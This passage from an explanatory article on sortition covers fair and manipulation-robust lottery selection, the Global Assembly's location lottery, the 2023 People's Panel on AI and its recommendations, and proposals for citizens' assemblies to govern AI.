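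Dropouts complicate selection further because the calculated chances apply to the original draw, not to the replacements. The Hertz Foundation lists the fairest way to replace dropouts among the questions Flanigan might still tackle.

### Lying and suspicion

The draw also relies on volunteers to describe themselves honestly. In the climate example, a volunteer who was concerned but claimed not to be could raise their chance of selection from below 9% to about 31%, and would take a place meant for someone with a different view. Organisers can ask for proof of age or address, but they can't check attitudes in the same way. Because leximin focuses on raising the lowest chances, it can leave other people's chances very high, which gives volunteers a reason to misrepresent themselves.

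Flanigan has since worked on this problem with Jennifer Liang, Ariel Procaccia and Sven Wang in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (2024). Baharav and Flanigan address fairness and transparency as well as resistance to manipulation in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024).

Transparency matters because the public may suspect that organisers picked the members themselves. In *Mini-Public Selection*, Flanigan and colleagues recall that a recruiter for the Irish Citizens' Assembly found seven participants through personal connections in 2017 and 2018, and that opponents of the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether the assembly was biased.

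For an assembly in Michigan, the *Nature* team helped the American group of by for* hold the final draw in public. They turned Leximin's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, some of them duplicates, numbered from 000 to 999. Lottery machines then picked the three digits of the winning panel's number live. A volunteer who was on 47 of the panels could see that their chance of being selected was 4.7%.

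Rounding the probabilities in this way could make a lottery less fair, though in Michigan the loss was negligible. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) gave theoretical guarantees for draws of this kind and found in tests on real pools that they could be both fair and transparent. People watching a live draw still can't see how the 1,000 panels got onto the list. In its online explainer, the foundation suggests that it may be worth giving up a little mathematical fairness for an algorithm that the public can more easily understand.

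### The Global Assembly

The foundation belonged to the coalition behind the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, according to Democracy International's *Global Assembly*. The assembly met online around the time of COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. No address list covers the whole world, so the organisers drew places first. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, a computer picked 100 points on the globe using NASA population density data. Local organisations near each point then recruited about four to six candidates, producing a pool of 675. StratifySelect chose the final members from this pool, one for each point.

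On paper, the result was very close to the target. Half of the members were women, and 60% regarded climate change as a global crisis, against a target of 59%. But *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) found that the recruitment was often not very random. Some local organisations signed up friends or acquaintances, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation. Lockdowns, crime and conflict had made it impractical or dangerous to approach strangers. These criticisms came partly from an insider, as Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees.

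The evaluation also found that the members were more varied than the opinions they voiced. About a third had answered that climate change was not a global crisis, yet climate denial did not feature in the group discussions. The members may have changed their minds, or the expert evidence may have narrowed the debate. Either way, selecting people by their answers on a form did not guarantee that those views would come up in discussion.

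The origin of the location lottery is disputed. Deborah Foulkes, an independent researcher and activist, claims to have devised the method and sent the foundation a written proposal in July 2020. According to Foulkes, the foundation then programmed the method and claimed sole authorship. The foundation does not appear to have replied in public. The organisers' summary, Global Assembly (2022), presents the location algorithm as an innovation but does not name a designer. Curato and colleagues mention the dispute in a footnote but did not investigate it.

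There is not enough public evidence to credit either side with the design. Foulkes's account is specific, but it comes from one party to the dispute. Survey researchers have long sampled places in proportion to their population, so more than one person could have thought of doing the same for a global assembly. A dated copy of the proposal, together with the foundation's early notes or code, would do much to settle the question.

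## The People's Panel on AI and Hennig's link to AI governance

In 2023 the Sortition Foundation recruited 11 members of the public for the People's Panel on AI. The panel brought them to London for four days during the UK government's AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park that focused on the most advanced AI systems. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, organised the panel, and Hopkins Van Mil, a firm that runs public deliberations, facilitated it.

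The members attended the AI Fringe rather than the summit itself. The Fringe was a separate series of events that Milltown Partners ran with companies, universities and charities to widen the discussion beyond the summit's agenda. Connected by Data called the exercise a "deliberative review" because the members judged a debate between other people as well as forming their own views.

### Recruitment from an opt-in list

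The foundation sent details to an opt-in list of potential participants, according to Davies, Connected by Data's research and practice director at the time, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*. For a typical citizens' assembly, it would have sent letters to thousands of random households. More than 490 people registered an interest, and the foundation drew 12 of them in a stratified lottery, so the average chance of selection was about 2.4%. Davies does not give the size of the list, so the response rate can't be calculated.

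The 12 were evenly split by gender and aged between 22 and 70. They came from rural and urban parts of England, and their ethnic mix broadly matched the UK's. The foundation also balanced the group by familiarity with AI, from people who could confidently explain how it works to people who had hardly thought about it. Tennison and Davies add in *Let's give people power over AI* that the draw took account of how deprived each person's area was. The members included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners. All 12 met on Zoom the week before the summit, but only 11 took part in London.

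The panel's members were chosen by lottery from people who had joined a list and then answered an email. People on such a list are probably keener than most to take part in public discussions, so the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public, one of the panel's partners, overstates how random the selection was when it says that members were "selected at random from across the UK". The organisers may have used the list because they had only six weeks to design and deliver the whole project.

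The panel's size also limited how closely stratification could match it to the population. Each of the 12 members made up about 8% of the panel, so a minority that forms 4% of the population would have either no members or twice its share.

### Four days in London

The organisers began with AI that the members already used, such as smart speakers, social media feeds and job application portals. Fear was the main emotion at the start, according to Tennison and Davies.

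On the Wednesday, members tried generative AI tools and talked one to one with scientists. Many were surprised to learn that a chatbot's knowledge stopped at a particular date. ChatGPT told them that Boris Johnson was prime minister as of its last update in January 2022, although the country had since changed prime minister twice. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, reports that learning about such limits made members more hopeful, because it put their worries in context. A panel that tried today's tools might be less reassured, because chatbots now routinely search the web and AI agents can do long pieces of work by themselves.

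Members also went to a Fringe session on public voice, where one of them asked whether the discussion was the wrong way round: "Shouldn't we start from talking about what is good for society?" That evening they drew up questions that did not mention AI, such as how people want to work and travel, and whether we need schools.

On the Thursday, the panel members watched recordings of the summit's closing session, then questioned four specialists, including Katie Arthur from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy. At another Fringe event they heard from Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who had drawn attention at the summit to calls to include randomly selected citizens on AI advisory bodies. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes the "postcard" they wrote at the end of the day from a 2028 in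 which AI had gone well. They imagined personalised education, automated prescriptions, higher crop yields and less screen time.

### The seven recommendations

The panel spent Friday morning on its recommendations and presented them that afternoon to an audience that included people from Google, Mozilla and the trade association techUK. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists them in full. In summary, the members asked for:

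1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south.
2. A UK system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions, drawing on evidence from roundtables of scientists, ethicists, civil society and industry.
3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, covering risks such as social media addiction as well as opportunities.
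4. A safe transition for workers, with training that employers might help to pay for through a dedicated tax.
5. A continuing national conversation about AI, which would include keeping the panel going.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency from everyone involved, for example through a "black box" like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would protect companies' intellectual property but could be opened when something went wrong.

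The training tax and the flight recorder are the most concrete ideas. The others, unsurprisingly after one morning of drafting, leave the difficult choices open, such as what powers a global body would have and what should happen when citizens and ministers disagree.

Panel members were often firmer in discussion than in the list. The panel's chapter in *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the AI Fringe's February 2024 report, records that members wanted binding law with penalties and asked why the UK was not following the European Union's lead. They also agreed, as red lines, that AI should not increase inequality, misuse personal data or replace human contact where human contact is better. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, adds that they did not want AI to replace judges or jurors.

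Members thought that the summit and the Fringe had paid too little attention to climate change, the power of technologists and the harm AI was already doing, particularly through social media. But they took the summit's concern with extreme risks seriously. They welcomed its comparisons with nuclear and airline safety, and wanted to hear more about practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

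Three of the recommendations call for citizens to be involved in governing AI. This is weaker evidence of public demand than it seems, because the organisers had asked members to imagine how people might take part in such decisions. Connected by Data exists to promote that kind of involvement, and the members had just spent a week taking part in it and enjoying it. This objection applies less to the proposals on jobs and transparency.

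### The evaluation and the effect on policy

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, funded an independent evaluation. The institute also supported the panel and had a seat on its advisory group, so it was not a disinterested funder. In a comment published on the Thursday, before the panel had written its recommendations, the evaluator called the project "highly ambitious" and praised the energy and adaptability of the team and the members. The comment is therefore not evidence of the recommendations' quality.

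Connected by Data later used the evaluation and the facilitators' report to write a policy briefing. The organisation's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) summarises the briefing's requests for a similar panel at future AI summits, money from event sponsors to pay for it, and a commitment from decision-makers to use the results. These are the organisers' conclusions, not the evaluator's findings. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the facilitation and also had a professional interest in the panel's success, said she had worried that six weeks would not do deliberation justice, but was so pleased with the outcome that she wanted to use "lightning deliberation" in other work.

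Two panel members, Janet and Sharif, opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December 2023, and others joined discussions about AI in schools. The panel also kept meeting monthly on Zoom, which the organisers had not planned. Connected by Data committed to supporting these meetings only until the end of March 2024 and was looking for sponsors to continue them.

There is little sign that the panel affected government policy. At an event in March 2024, Connected by Data (2024) said that getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously was still a challenge. It also acknowledged that panels tied to a particular event may give the public a voice without making them decision-makers.

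The closest connection to government came a year after the summit, through a different group. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* describes a six-person panel that advised a research programme from 2024 to 2025. Three of its members, Margaret, Sharif and Adam, share first names with members of the 2023 panel and are probably the same people. In November 2024 the group gave DSIT officials its views on early designs for a "digital centre of government". The organisers had chosen its members from applicants with experience of public engagement on AI, so the group was not a fresh sample of the public.

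### What a panel of eleven can show

The panel is decent evidence that people who know little about AI can ask sensible questions and agree on coherent proposals within a week, since a single group is enough to show that this is possible. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the members at a presentation that they had got down to the most important points, although as an invited guest he was unlikely to say anything harsh.

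The panel cannot show what the British public thinks. Even with a perfectly random sample, if seven of eleven members supported a proposal, the result would be compatible with support from about 31% to 89% of the population. The panel was not a perfectly random sample, and it had no members from outside England. The AI Fringe report says that "no one group can speak for the entire public", and that members did not agree on everything.

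One panel also does not show how much the outcome depended on the speakers, the facilitators or a few forceful members. The organisers would have needed several panels with different programmes to find out. The results of a Swiss citizens' assembly on AI, which met in November 2025, offer some reassurance. Its 40 members produced 20 proposals, and EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne that published them, lists public awareness, support for people changing careers and responsible practices among the themes. The overlap with the London panel suggests that its priorities did not arise by chance. But these are fairly obvious concerns, and two groups could easily share them while disagreeing about what to do.

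The government also had no duty to respond to the panel. As with most assemblies so far, the members' good conduct is therefore weak evidence of how a randomly selected body would behave if it had real power, such as the power to license or ban an AI model.

### Hennig's own part

Searches for a statement by Hennig on AI found none. The documented link between him and AI governance is the foundation's recruitment work, though Davies's account of the selection mentions the foundation but not Hennig. His case for sortition is not evidence of his views on AI, since someone who wants to replace politicians with randomly selected citizens could think that AI is extremely dangerous or that the danger is exaggerated, and could favour strict regulation or very little.

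The foundation has since recruited a much larger panel on a related technology, the UK Government's People's Panel on Digital ID, by inviting thousands of households at random. *Beyond Digital ID* (Purser, 2026) reports that about 120 members met on evenings and weekends in June 2026. The panel was part of an official consultation, which gave it a clearer route to ministers than the AI panel had. Its subject was digital identity, so it is not evidence of further work on AI.

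### Proposals for citizens' assemblies on AI

Other people have argued for governing AI through citizens' assemblies. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) called for a global assembly on AI, alongside local ones, several months before the London panel met. In Scotland, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 report that recommends a permanent, properly funded assembly. It cites a survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

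Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, returned to the subject in 2026 with a more urgent plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would still prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, but fears that AI is moving too fast for that. She therefore proposes starting with an online consultation through the big companies' chatbots, which could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. People around the world would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, combined with referendums where possible, and then a global citizens' assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text. The result would have moral force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it.

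Landemore acknowledges that the first step is flawed, because chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and the models that summarise their answers have their own values and tend to flatten moral differences. She hopes the slower stages would correct these faults, but the companies might treat the early draft as sufficient and lose interest in the rest.

Her own examples give some grounds for this worry. In 2023 Anthropic used principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans to train an experimental model, which was less biased in some respects than the standard one. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026, with advice from the model and some outside experts. Landemore advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input, and she says it never came close to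 what the company's reach would allow. Neither company has bound itself to act on the public's answers.

Tennison and Davies warn that global, technology-based consultation tends to be shallow and demands digital skills that most people lack. They would rather start with discussions in particular workplaces, schools and hospitals, because the right answer often depends on the setting. People may welcome a chatbot for fixing a broadband connection but not as a substitute for mental health care. This approach seems right for decisions about how to use AI, but a local group can do little about how a company on another continent trains a model.

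Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks to consider which decisions an assembly should take. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to working out why an AI system failed, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would have to act, but within limits that an assembly had helped set beforehand.

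This division is sensible, and the London panel's work mostly fits it. Members set out values and red lines, and left the engineering of their flight recorder to others. But the tasks are harder to separate in practice, because people can't decide how much risk to accept without some estimate of the risk, or judge how a regulator handled an accident without knowing what caused it. Even an assembly limited to values and review would therefore depend on experts, which carries the risks that Michigan's redistricting commissioners discovered.
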